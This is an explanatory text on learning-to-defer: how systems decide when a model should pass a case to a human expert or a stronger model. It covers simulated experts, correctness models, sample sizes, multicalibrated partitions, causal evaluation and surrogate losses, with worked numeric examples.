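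Bouchard observed the same cancellation in cascades of language models. He simulated confidence scores that depended more and more on how hard each question was for all the models, while keeping their AUROC for predicting whether the current model's answer was correct at 0.90. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the first model's score became better at predicting whether the answer returned after deferral was correct, with its AUROC rising from 0.67 to 0.93. The average improvement over random deferral fell from 3.9 percentage points to −1.1.

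However, cascades of two language models that use ordinary confidence scores beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average, depending on the benchmark and the score. Deferring based only on the model's uncertainty is therefore a reasonable default when the second party is stronger on nearly everything. It is riskier with people, who may be weaker than the model on the cases that are hard for it.

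Even when a model defers to another model, whether deferral helps depends on the type of case. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a cascade of models that looked for several types of *hallucination*, meaning false or unsupported statements in AI-written text. Each model passed the items it was least confident about to the next. For three types, accuracy was highest when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of the items. For another type, every deferral rate tested lowered accuracy.

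Accuracy can also fail to improve because the second party makes too few errors that the model would avoid. A system is more accurate than its human alone only if the model keeps enough cases that it gets right and the human would have got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) counted the equivalent cases in a cascade where a cheap model compared pairs of texts and sent the uncertain pairs to a fallback model. On six of seven sets of pairs, the cheap model's errors were concentrated among its less confident verdicts. But the best cascade for each set kept at most 14 pairs that the cheap model got right and the fallback got wrong.

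### A simulated human who is unreliable on one group

Madras and colleagues made their inconsistent decision-maker less reliable on younger defendants to test whether a learned rule can find a region where the human is weak. They ran the experiment on COMPAS, which holds about 11,000 defendants' records, and Heritage Health, which holds about 67,000 patient records. The Heritage Health task was to predict whether a patient's Charlson Index, a score based on serious illnesses, was above zero.

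In the health data, the simulated human was a neural network that also saw the patient's main diagnosis group. It was wrong about 16% of patients, compared with 21% for a baseline model. The researchers then flipped each of its decisions about men with a probability of 30%. If the network and the baseline were each equally accurate for both sexes before the flips, this would have lowered the network's accuracy on men from 84% to 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3, or about 64%. The simulated human would then have been about 5 points more accurate than the baseline on women and about 15 points less accurate on men.

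To compare the learned rule with one trained on a fixed penalty, they varied the size of the penalty for handing over a case, which changed the overall deferral rate. The learned rule favoured women over men, just as it had favoured older defendants over younger ones. In both datasets, the gap between groups was larger than under the fixed penalty. On COMPAS, the first 10% of cases that the fixed-penalty rule handed over helped little more than the last 10%. With the learned rule, roughly the first 40% of handovers raised the system's accuracy.

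The rule could do this only because it took the case itself as input. Madras and colleagues also had a simpler design, which set two thresholds on the model's output and deferred the cases that fell between them. They left it out of this experiment because it would have treated a man and a woman the same way if they had the same predicted probability.

### What simulated humans can show

With a simulated human, the researcher knows H(x) exactly and can get an answer for every case, so they can score any deferral rule and check whether it recovers the pattern they put in. With real people, answers are expensive and the true pattern is unknown. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) found only two public collections of real answers suitable for systems that choose among several people. One had 4,374 X-rays, and the other had 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 online workers, who labelled an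 average of about 87 each.

A simulated human can't show how real errors are distributed, and the usual ways of building one distort that distribution. Madras and colleagues simulated the human with the same kind of neural network as the model and gave it most of the same inputs. Alves and colleagues point out that this may make the two agree more than a person and a model would. If so, the simulation understates how often one could correct the other. Mozannar and Sontag's simulated expert, who is perfect on some classes and guesses on the rest, has the opposite problem. The divide between its strengths and weaknesses is much sharper than any in the X-ray or melanoma data, so deferring correctly to it is easier than deferring correctly to a real expert.

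To improve on earlier simulated experts, Alves and colleagues simulated 50 fraud analysts who review applications for bank accounts. Each analyst's probability of error depends on a weighted combination of the application's features and, for some, on a model's score. Some analysts rely heavily on the model, and others are biased against older customers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also argues that simulated errors should depend on each case's features, since people make more mistakes on harder tasks. The simulated analysts are more varied than their predecessors, but the researchers still chose the formula that produces their errors.

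One remedy is to repeat a simulated experiment with real answers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) did this with the online workers who labelled CIFAR-10H, because real annotators' errors are noisy and correlated. Its proposed training method kept a stable accuracy with these workers, as it had with simulated experts. However, each result came from a single run, and labelling small photographs is very different from diagnosing patients.

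### Choosing one answer can waste information

The rule derived above is optimal among rules that output either the model's answer or the human's, but a system that combines the two can sometimes do much better. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give an example with two yes-or-no features and four equally likely classes, one for each combination of the features. The model sees only the first feature, such as a pattern in the patient's vital signs, and the expert sees only the second, such as something the patient said. Each can narrow the answer to two classes and then has to guess, so each is right half the time.

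If both guess at random, H(x) and M(x) are 0.5 everywhere and no deferral rule can do better than 50%. Even an oracle router, which picks a correct answer whenever either party gives one, would average 75%, because both are wrong on a quarter of cases. Yet a system that received both features would always be right. The 50% limit depends on the random guessing. If the expert always guessed as though the first feature were "no", a rule with access to that feature could defer exactly when the expert was correct, and the system would reach 75%.

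Pugnana and colleagues propose *learning to ask*, in which a rule decides when to consult the expert and a second model then combines the expert's input with the original features. They tested it on about 4,400 chest X-rays, where the task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. The combined system was no more accurate than ordinary deferral when the expert gave only a yes-or-no answer, but it was up to about five percentage points more accurate when the expert gave a probability for each of four conditions. That difference was largest when the model decided only 10% of cases itself.

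Simple probability explains why yes-or-no answers added so little. Suppose the human is equally accurate on healthy and sick patients and, for a given true diagnosis, the human's errors are independent of the model's. If the two agree, the best combined answer is the one they share, and if they disagree, it comes from whichever is more reliable on that case. This is the same answer the optimal deferral rule gives. To improve on that rule, the human has to provide more than a yes or no, such as how sure they are or what they saw.

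The five-point improvement probably overstates what one doctor's probabilities would add. The stand-in for the expert's uncertainty was the share of physicians, out of at least three, who had reported each condition, and the yes-or-no answer was drawn at random based on that share. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from pooling several physicians' opinions.

In region C of the four-region example, the model alone gets 130 of the 200 patients right and the doctor alone gets 110. If the doctor saw all 200 and said which 40 had an earlier test result, the system could use the doctor's answer for those 40 and the model's for the other 160, and get 38 + 104 = 142 right. That is 12 more than the model alone, but the doctor would have to see 200 patients, so combining answers is worthwhile only if each consultation counts as less than 0.06 of an error.

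## Estimating where the human is reliable

The examples so far have stated H(x), but in practice a designer has to estimate it from a person's past answers. Each record needs the features x, the correct answer y and the human's answer m. For one lesion, x might be a photograph and the patient's age, y the biopsy result "melanoma", and m the doctor's answer "harmless mole". Most training data lack m, because ordinary machine learning doesn't use it.

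### A second model that predicts human errors

Mozannar and Sontag describe the most direct way to use these triples, which they call the confidence score method. The designer trains a classifier on x and y as usual and uses its confidence to estimate M(x). The designer then labels each record 1 if the human was right and 0 if not, and trains a separate *correctness model* to predict that label from x. The correctness model's output estimates H(x), and the system defers whenever this estimate is higher than the classifier's confidence. With enough data and flexible enough models, the method arrives at the optimal rule.

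The correctness model only has to predict whether a person will be right, not which wrong answer they would give, so its task is a yes-or-no question however many classes there are. But competent people make few errors for it to learn from. The simulated CIFAR-10H worker, who was right 95.2% of the time, would make about 240 errors on 5,000 images, with about 45 on cats and only 11 on horses.

Comparing the two estimates makes sense only if both are calibrated. Suppose the correctness model estimates that the doctor is right 90% of the time on some group of lesions, but the true figure is 80%. The classifier's estimated and true accuracy on the same group are both 85%. The system will defer these lesions to the doctor and make five fewer correct diagnoses per hundred than if it had used the classifier. One remedy is to group held-out records by predicted value and replace each prediction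 with the share of right answers in its group.

A simpler remedy is to adjust the cutoff score above which the system defers to the human. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that score each case this way. The designer picks the cutoff that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, or the one that gives a required coverage. Moving the cutoff fixes the problem if the correctness model overestimates the doctor's accuracy by ten points everywhere, but no single cutoff can correct an overestimate that occurs only on non-pigmented lesions.

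The direct method also needs a lot of data, because it trains two networks. Mozannar and Sontag compared it with a single network that learned to classify and to defer together, using their simulated expert who knew five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With 2,000 training images, the direct method reached 62.3% accuracy and the single network 70.1%.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose that the human is right on 85% of cases in a region and the model on 80%. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a conventional test at the 5% level. If both answer the same cases and their errors are independent, the number of cases needed is about

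n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [H(1 − H) + M(1 − M)] / (H − M)² = 7.84 · (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 900.

The gap is easier to detect when the human and the model make errors on the same cases, because only cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong help distinguish their accuracy. If the model also missed every case that the human missed, about 150 cases would be enough. That is still more than the average of about 87 tweets per worker in the collection Alves and colleagues found.

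The four-region example shows how quickly a designer can run out of data. Suppose its 1,000 cases were the designer's whole sample, and both the human and the model had answered each one.

| Region | Cases in the sample | True accuracy gap | Cases needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | −0.05 | 430 |
| B | 300 | +0.12 | 130 |
| C | 200 | −0.10 | 370 |
| D | 100 | +0.15 | 120 |

Only region B has enough.

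A deferral rule can still work without statistically significant gaps in accuracy, because it has to choose either the human or the model and can choose whichever did better in the sample. If the human's true accuracy is 85% and the model's is 80%, a rule based on 100 cases would wrongly choose the model about 18% of the time. Each wrong choice lowers accuracy in that region by five points, so the average loss is about 0.9 points. Wrong choices are most likely where the gap is small, and there they lower accuracy only slightly.

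Searching through many regions for the ones where the human does better is riskier. If a human and a model are both right 80% of the time in each of 20 regions, with 100 cases per region, the observed gap in a region will typically be off by five or six points by chance. The region that looks best for the human will show a lead of about 10 points on average. If the designer defers every region in which the human came out ahead, the gain estimated from the same data will be about 4.5 points on those cases, although the true gain is zero.

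Held-out data correct this. The designer chooses the regions using one part of the records and measures the gap on another part, which had no influence on the choice. In the example, the held-out gap would average zero. Splitting the records leaves a smaller sample for each step, and the correction works only once. If the designer looks at the held-out results and redraws the regions, new estimates from the same records will be too favourable again.

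Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 emergency patients who had bleeding in the digestive tract. They wanted to know for which patients physicians' decisions to admit or discharge added information to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score calculated from nine facts about the patient. They set aside 20% of the patients for validation and grouped the other 2,893 by those nine facts, which produced 669 groups averaging about four patients each. At the 5% level, up to 33 groups could look significant by chance, so they applied the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 669. They concluded that the data could show that physicians added information on average, but that identifying which patients would benefit was a severe multiple-testing problem.

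### Grouping cases that algorithms cannot tell apart

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues get round this by forming far fewer groups. They put cases together if the available algorithms cannot usefully distinguish them, even when the features differ. Let F be the set of algorithms that a designer could realistically use, Y the outcome and S a set of cases. S is *α-indistinguishable* if

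|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every f in F.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. When α is small, no algorithm in F gives noticeably higher predictions to the patients in S who have the disease than to those who don't. A *multicalibrated partition* divides all cases into sets S₁ to S_K that each meet this condition.

If F contains only a few algorithms, the designer can build the partition by grouping cases that receive similar predictions from all of them. If F is infinite, a procedure called boosting constructs a single predictor that no member of F can improve much on any group of cases with similar predictions. Each group then forms one set. For the emergency patients, the researchers took F to be all decision trees that reach a prediction in at most three questions. This grouped more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics into seven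 sets.

The researchers' Algorithm 1 then brings in the human:

1. In each set S_k, collect the pairs of human prediction Ŷ and true outcome Y from the training data.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts Y from Ŷ alone.
3. For a new case, find the set it belongs to, ask the human, and put the human's prediction through that set's regression.

Theorem 4.1 guarantees that this works, given a valid partition and enough data to fit the regressions accurately. With a straight-line regression, and for every algorithm f in F and every set S_k,

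(squared error of the regression) + 4 · Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ (squared error of f) + 2α.

In outline, the proof starts from the squared error of predicting the average outcome for everyone in a set, which equals the variance of Y. An algorithm whose predictions barely covary with Y can reduce this error by at most 2α. The regression on the human's prediction reduces the error by Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ. Since Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most ¼, so the reduction is at least 4 · Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)².

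This method combines judgements, unlike a deferral rule. If the human's predictions have no covariance with the outcome in some set, the regression gives them no weight. If the human is usually wrong there, the regression reverses their answer, which no deferral rule would do.

### The atelectasis patients

Alur and colleagues tested the approach on detecting atelectasis in 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms labeled the same 148 X-rays (29.6%) "positive", so none of them could distinguish among those patients.

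The published detection rates fit only one split of the 148 patients: 106 with atelectasis and 42 without. The counts below follow from it.

| Reader | Patients with atelectasis found (of 106) | Patients without it recognised (of 42) | Correct answers (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

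Alur and colleagues scored the readers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, a rescaled covariance between answers and outcomes. It is zero for any reader who gives every patient the same answer, as all eight algorithms did here, so all three radiologists beat them. But a deferral rule that counts errors would gain almost nothing, because sending these patients to radiologist 1 or 3 adds one correct answer and sending them to radiologist 2 loses nine. If a missed disease counts twice as much as a false alarm, the algorithms do better than all three radiologists.

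The radiologists' answers are more useful as evidence. When radiologist 1 said "yes", 89 of 113 patients (79%) had atelectasis. When the answer was "no", 17 of 35 (49%) had it. A combined system could report those two probabilities, whereas the algorithms gave every patient the same answer. Predicting the average of 72% for all 148 patients gives a squared error of 0.203, and using radiologist 1's answers lowers it to about 0.187.

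The researchers found similar groups for two of the four other conditions they tested. For the other two, the results were in the same direction, but the sample was too small to be sure. They drew the groups using only the algorithms' predictions, so they could not have picked patients on whom the radiologists happened to do well. They warn that the confidence intervals for the algorithms aren't strictly valid, because the algorithms' own predictions defined the groups.

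In another experiment, people looked at photographs of teams who had attempted an escape room and guessed whether each team had succeeded. An algorithm built from decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. Yet in every group of photographs that the algorithm scored alike, the people's guesses still carried information about the outcome. Combining the two could therefore improve predictions, even though the people were less accurate.

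### Human answers for only part of the data

Collecting human answers for a whole training set is expensive. In their CIFAR-10H experiment, Mozannar and Sontag assumed that only some images had them. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had correct labels but no human answers. They randomly split the 10,000 images with human answers into equal halves for training and testing, and repeated the split ten times.

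They first trained a correctness model on the 5,000 training images with human answers, then used it to guess whether the worker would have been right on each of the other 50,000. These guesses let them train the classifier and the deferral rule together on all 55,000 images. They compared this with the direct method and with a two-step method, which trained on the 50,000 images first and then learned to defer from the 5,000. The last column in the table can be calculated from the other three.

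| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Model's accuracy on the images it kept | Human accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in the missing answers | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% | about 93% |
| Two steps | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% | about 93% |
| Direct method | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% | about 91% |

The simulated worker alone scored 95.2%. The direct method was no more accurate, but it sent the worker only a fifth of the images. Filling in the answers added a point of accuracy and sent the worker nearly half of the images. The two-step method came within 0.3 points of that accuracy, a gap about the same as the variation between random splits, so most of the improvement over the direct method probably came from training the classifier and the rule together. With all three methods, the worker was less accurate on the deferred images than on images in general, so the images that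 were hard for the model were evidently harder for people too.

Filling in answers adds no new information about the human. If the correctness model has missed one of the human's weaknesses in the 5,000 images, the answers it fills in for the other 50,000 will miss it too. Still, *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) had success generating artificial human answers in a similar way. It tested the method on one data set with simulated people and another with radiologists' actual predictions. On both, a few answers per class were enough for the system to outperform both the AI and the human. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) deals with teams in which each case has answers from only some of the members, or from none.

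### People who were not in the training data

A doctor who has just joined the clinic has no records there. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains a deferral rule on many people so that it can adapt to a new one. The rule takes x and a *context set*, a small sample of cases that the new person has answered, together with the correct answers. A radiologist could provide one by diagnosing some old cases before a shift. The rule then estimates H(x) for that person.

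One version starts with a rule for the average person and adjusts it with a little training on the context set. Another uses a network that turns the context set into a numerical summary of the person's abilities. The network can also weight past cases by their similarity to the current one, so the person's record on other cars counts most when the current picture shows a car.

In a demonstration with artificial data, the model had to guess on one cluster of cases, and the available person was right 1%, 80% or 95% of the time. A rule based on the average person deferred the same cases whichever person was available, while the adaptive rule deferred the whole difficult cluster to the best person and nothing to the worst. Tailor and colleagues then tested their method on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, using context sets of 50 to 140 cases and simulated people, half of whom had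 not appeared in training. Its advantage was largest when the people had different strengths and shrank as they became more alike.

Without a context set, one version of the system kept nearly 99% of cases. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, which is true only if the model is at least as accurate as a typical newcomer. If nearly all doctors are more accurate than the model on palm and sole lesions, a system with no information about the new doctor should still defer those cases.

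*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduced the number of labelled cases per person to as few as 20, or two per class on CIFAR-10. A network predicts whether each person would be correct on unlabelled images, and these predictions train the deferral rule. As the number of labelled cases grew, the system's accuracy quickly approached that of one trained on complete answers. But each simulated person was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, so one example per class would be enough to show which classes they get right. Someone who is right on 91% of cats would get two out of two right 83% of the time, so two examples give very little information about how often that person is wrong.

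With so few cases, it helps to start from what is known about people in general. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to modelling each expert. Suppose that doctors typically get 90% of cases in some class right, and that the designer gives this prior the weight of 20 cases. If a new doctor gets three out of five right, the simplest Bayesian estimate of their accuracy is (18 + 3)/(20 + 5), or 84%, compared with a raw score of 60%.

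All of this assumes that newcomers resemble the people in the training data. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports that earlier methods can fail when newcomers differ, because they learn shortcuts tied to particular classes. Its own deferral rule receives only general facts, such as the model's confidence in its most likely class and the person's estimated skill on that class, and never the class's name. In tests on medical images and on everyday photographs labelled by real people, the rule improved deferral to unfamiliar people and needed fewer human answers than the alternatives.

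### Missing answers and missing outcomes

A deferral system in use records the human's answer only when it defers. Those answers give a fair estimate of H(x) in the regions where it defers, because the rule chose the cases using x alone. The system collects no evidence about the human in regions where it always keeps the case, so if the first estimate of H(x) was too low there, new data will never correct it.

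The designer can solve this by sending the human a random share of the cases that the rule would keep. If the share is 10%, each case sent counts as ten in the estimate, which is called inverse-probability weighting. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* uses this technique for records that lack some of the advice an expert could have received. The weighted estimate is right on average, but seeing only a tenth of the records makes its variance at least ten times as large.

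To reduce that noise, the paper uses a reference expert whose errors are known on every record. Suppose the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and another expert is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong. The other expert's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. In a deferral system, the model could serve as the reference because it can answer every case.

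Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, train a deferral rule while it is in use, with feedback only on whichever party answered. They prove that over T cases its *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best rule available, grows no faster than T to the power ⅔. When the number of cases rises eightfold, the guaranteed limit on the average extra loss per case therefore halves. In an experiment on CIFAR-10H images with random noise added, they divided the workers' labels among three simulated experts, each reliable on four classes. The experts the method consulted were substantially more accurate than those chosen at random.

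Sometimes the correct answer is also missing, because someone's decision determined whether it would be observed. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. Suppose that a doctor admits 200 of 1,000 emergency patients, and 150 of them turn out to need treatment. If nobody follows up the 800 who went home, the doctor's accuracy could be anything from 15% to 95%. Following up a random sample of the 800 solves this. If 76 of 80 sampled patients turn out to be fine, the estimated accuracy is (150 + 760)/1,000, or 91%. Reweighting the admitted patients doesn't solve it, because the doctor may have sent people home for reasons not recorded in x.

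Treatment can also make a doctor's correct decision to admit a patient look like a false alarm, because it may prevent the complication that justified the admission.

### Measuring the effect of a system in use

Once a system is running, its owners may want to know how deferral has affected its accuracy. Palomba and colleagues treat this as a causal question. Each case has two potential outcomes: whether the answer would be right if the human gave it, and whether it would be right if the model did. The effect of deferring a case is 1 if only the human would be right, −1 if only the model would be right, and 0 if both would be right or both wrong.

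On a platform that moderates posts, the model can answer every post, including those that moderators decide. The average effect of deferral is then the moderators' accuracy minus the model's on the deferred posts whose correct answers are known. Multiplying this effect by the share of cases deferred gives the system's improvement over the model alone. In the four-region example, deferring B and D has an average effect of 51/400, or about 12.8 points, and improves overall accuracy by 5.1 points.

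Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral systems on artificial data and four real data sets. On CIFAR-10H, deferring to people with the best system raised accuracy on the deferred images by an average of about 2 points when it deferred everything and about 27 points when it deferred only a tenth. Deferring a tenth therefore raised overall accuracy by about 2.7 points, more than having people label everything. Results were similar for hate speech detection. For galaxy classification, deferring the most favourable tenth appeared to raise accuracy on those images by 9.6 points, but this was not significant after correction for the study's 665 tests.

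A rule with a large average effect isn't necessarily a good one. Deferring only region D has a higher effect (15 points) than deferring B and D, but it is the worse rule because it adds only 15 correct answers instead of 51. The average effect can also be positive when some deferrals reduce accuracy. Deferring B, C and D has an effect of about 5 points, even though the human does worse than the model in region C.

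The calculation is harder if nobody has the model's answers for the deferred cases, which can happen when the model is expensive to run or its owner won't share those answers with an outside auditor. The reverse problem occurs when a hospital that used to rely on doctors for everything gives some patients to a model, because the doctors no longer diagnose those patients. Palomba and colleagues address both situations with a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares cases just above the cutoff for deferral with cases just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a jump in accuracy at the cutoff must come from the change in who answers.

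That jump is the gap between human and model accuracy on borderline cases, and it shows which way to move the cutoff. The system should defer more if the human is more accurate there by more than the penalty for a handover, and less if the human is less accurate. In the artificial data, the human was 36 points less accurate than the model at the cutoff when coverage was 20%, and 49 points more accurate when coverage was 60%. At 40% and 50%, where the system as a whole was most accurate, there was no detectable difference.

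On the real data sets, most of the estimates at the cutoff were not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues suggest that the test sets were too small and that the human and the model may have been nearly equal at the cutoff. The two sides also contain different cases, so even a simple comparison of 85% with 80% accuracy would need about 900 cases on each side, all close to the cutoff.

The design assumes that, without the change of decision-maker, accuracy would vary smoothly around the cutoff. Data can contradict this assumption but not confirm it. Both calculations also assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the result on another, which would be false if a longer queue made the human hurry.

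## Training the model to cover the cases humans get wrong

A deferral rule fitted to a finished model can only choose between the answers that the model and the human already give. If the model has little capacity or training data, the designer can sometimes get better results by training it for the cases it won't defer to the human.

Mozannar and Sontag explain this with a population of two groups and a model that can separate two classes only with a straight line. The human is always right on the majority group, where no straight line separates the classes. A straight line works for the minority group, but a model trained on everyone will probably end up with a line that fits neither group. If another straight line can separate the two groups, the deferral rule can use it to send the majority to the human, and the model then only has to fit the minority.

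Suppose, with invented figures, that the majority has 600 cases and the minority 400.

| Model | Correct in the majority | Correct in the minority | Model alone | System, with the human taking the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise line | 450 | 300 | 750 | 900 |
| Line fitted to the minority | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |

A designer who chose the model by its own accuracy would pick the compromise line and lose 100 correct answers.

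### One loss for classifying and deferring

The system's error rate is a poor guide for training a network, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually changes none of its answers. A surrogate loss changes smoothly, so it shows which way to adjust the weights. Mozannar and Sontag's network has one output for each class and an extra one for deferral. A softmax function turns the outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1. If p_defer is the largest, the system defers, and otherwise it gives the class with the largest output. For a case with correct answer y and human answer m, the loss is

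L = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer.

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it raises the output for the correct class. The second term applies only if the human was right, and it raises the deferral output. Because the outputs sum to 1, the first term lowers the deferral output whenever the human was wrong.

On a case that the human got right, the two terms conflict, and the loss is lowest when p_y and p_defer are both 0.5. If the network defers such a case decisively, with p_defer at 0.99 and p_y at 0.01, the second term is almost zero, but the first is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. The network therefore incurs a large penalty for failing to classify a case that it was right to defer. In the two-group example, this penalty shifts the model's line back towards the majority.

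Mozannar and Sontag therefore also tried a version with a weight, α, on the first term for cases that the human gets right:

L_α = −(α · 1{m = y} + 1{m ≠ y}) · log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer.

With α = 1, this is the original loss. With α = 0, the model learns to classify from only the cases the human got wrong, so the majority group no longer affects its line.

### What the outputs mean after training

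To find the outputs that minimise the original loss, take all the cases with the same features x and average over their correct answers and the human's answers. The average loss is

−Σ P(y | x) · log p_y − H(x) · log p_defer,

where the sum runs over the classes. This is a weighted sum of negative logarithms. At its minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot lower the loss, so the ratio of weight to output must be the same for every output. Each output is therefore its weight divided by the total weight. The class weights sum to 1 and the deferral weight is H(x), which gives

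p_y = P(y | x) / (1 + H(x)) and p_defer = H(x) / (1 + H(x)).

The denominators are equal, so the deferral output is largest exactly when H(x) is greater than M(x), as the optimal rule requires. In region B of the four-region example, where H(x) is 0.92 and M(x) is 0.80, the deferral output is 0.48 and the best class output is 0.42, so the system defers. In region C the outputs are 0.35 and 0.42, so the model classifies the case itself. Researchers call a surrogate loss *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions gives the optimal rule.

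Any other value of α breaks this guarantee. If the human's accuracy at x does not depend on which class is correct, the same calculation shows that the system defers when

H(x) ≥ M(x) · (1 − (1 − α) · H(x)).

With α = 0.5, this condition holds in all four regions. A flexible network trained that way would defer all 1,000 cases and get 831 right instead of 871. The weight does less harm when the human is perfect or guessing, because H(x) is then far from M(x) on most cases.

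### Calibration and the one-vs-all repair

Solving p_defer = H/(1 + H) for H gives an estimate of human accuracy:

H(x) = p_defer / (1 − p_defer).

Since H(x) cannot exceed 1, the correct deferral output cannot exceed 0.5, but the softmax function doesn't enforce that limit. An output of 0.6 would mean that the human is right 150% of the time. Small errors near the limit also matter, since outputs of 0.45 and 0.50 correspond to accuracies of 82% and 100%.

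In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated a human who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate of human accuracy was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. When they capped those values at 1, the estimates still differed from the observed accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average.

Their repair replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each output. With φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) and g for an output's raw score, the *one-vs-all* loss is

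φ(g_y) + Σ φ(−g_k) + [φ(g_defer) if the human was right, φ(−g_defer) if not],

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The part in brackets is the loss for predicting whether the human will be right, so the deferral output is now a correctness model inside the same network. Passing its score through a logistic function gives an estimate of H(x) that always lies between 0 and 1. The average calibration error fell to 3.0 points. The loss is also consistent, and on hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions the system was about as accurate as with the softmax version or more so. One drawback is that the network's class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1.

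*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proved that every loss of this form that treats the deferral output as one more interchangeable class has the same fault, so softmax itself is not the cause. The human's accuracy is separate from the class probabilities, which must sum to 1. Cao and colleagues therefore apply softmax to the classes alone and use a different function for the human's accuracy.

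Miscalibration doesn't necessarily change whether the human or the model answers, because the rule only compares outputs. It becomes a problem when the designer adds a penalty for using the human's time, because the decision then depends on the size of the accuracy gap between the human and the model. It also misleads anyone who reads the estimate as the risk of a human error.

### Gains in simulations

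Mozannar and Sontag tested the two-group idea on artificial data with ten features. In each of 200 trials, they drew new group sizes and bell-shaped clusters of cases, with 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing. The simulated human used the best possible rule for one group. The model and the deferral rule could use only linear boundaries. They compared joint training with the confidence score method, which trains a classifier and a correctness model separately.

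With α = 0, joint training was 6.39 points more accurate on average (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1), and it did as well as a system that was given each case's group. With α at 0.5 or 1, it only matched the confidence score method. The consistent version of the loss therefore gave no advantage in the kind of situation that motivated joint training, because it still trained the model to fit the group that the human would handle.

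The results on photographs came from the versions with α at 0.5 and 1. The simulated human recognised the first k of the ten CIFAR-10 classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. Joint training beat the confidence score method by about one point on average across the values of k. The lead of almost eight points with only 2,000 training images came from the same experiment, at k = 5. If that lead arose because joint training needs only one network, as Mozannar and Sontag suggest, the model didn't have to specialise to achieve it.

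On CIFAR-100, with a human who was right 94% of the time on the first k classes, joint training beat the confidence score method by an average of 1.6 points for k between 30 and 90. It had hardly any lead on a set of about 25,000 tweets that might contain hate speech. When the simulated human was 75% accurate on one dialect and 90% accurate on the rest, joint training reached 92.9% and the confidence score method 92.4%. A system given the human's true error rates reached only 93.2%, so there was little room for improvement.

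The model in the CIFAR-10 experiment was also weaker than it had to be. Mozannar and Sontag used a small network without the usual step of training on altered copies of the images. It scored 90.5% on its own, whereas a tuned network of the same type can reach 96.2%. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a human to correct, so these gains may not carry over to it.

### When a perfect pair exists and training misses it

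Consistency is a guarantee about minimising the loss over all possible functions, so it does not apply to a model that can only draw straight lines. *Realizable consistency* is a guarantee for such restricted models. It concerns cases where some model and some deferral rule of the permitted kinds would together make no errors. A loss is realizable-consistent if, in these cases, minimising it within those kinds always finds such a pair.

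Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Who Should Predict?* that earlier methods fail this test. They generated data for which a linear model and a linear rule could reach zero error with the human's help. The additive loss above, the one-vs-all loss and the confidence score method all left the error well above zero.

The task is difficult because it can require learning the overlap of two half-spaces from examples, which is a known hard problem. If the human always answers "no", the system can say "yes" only where the rule keeps the case and the model says "yes", and each of these regions is a half-space. So unless NP = RP, no fast algorithm can be sure of beating a coin toss by any fixed margin, even when a perfect pair of rule and model exists. NP = RP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check has a fast randomised algorithm.

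The 2023 paper offers two solutions to this problem. The exact method is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that commercial software can solve by systematic search. Each training case gets one yes-or-no variable for whether the model is wrong and another for whether the rule defers. The program minimises the actual number of errors the system makes on the training data, and the designer can add constraints such as a limit on deferrals. Solving the program becomes too slow on large data sets.

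The other method is a new surrogate loss:

L = −2 · log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_defer).

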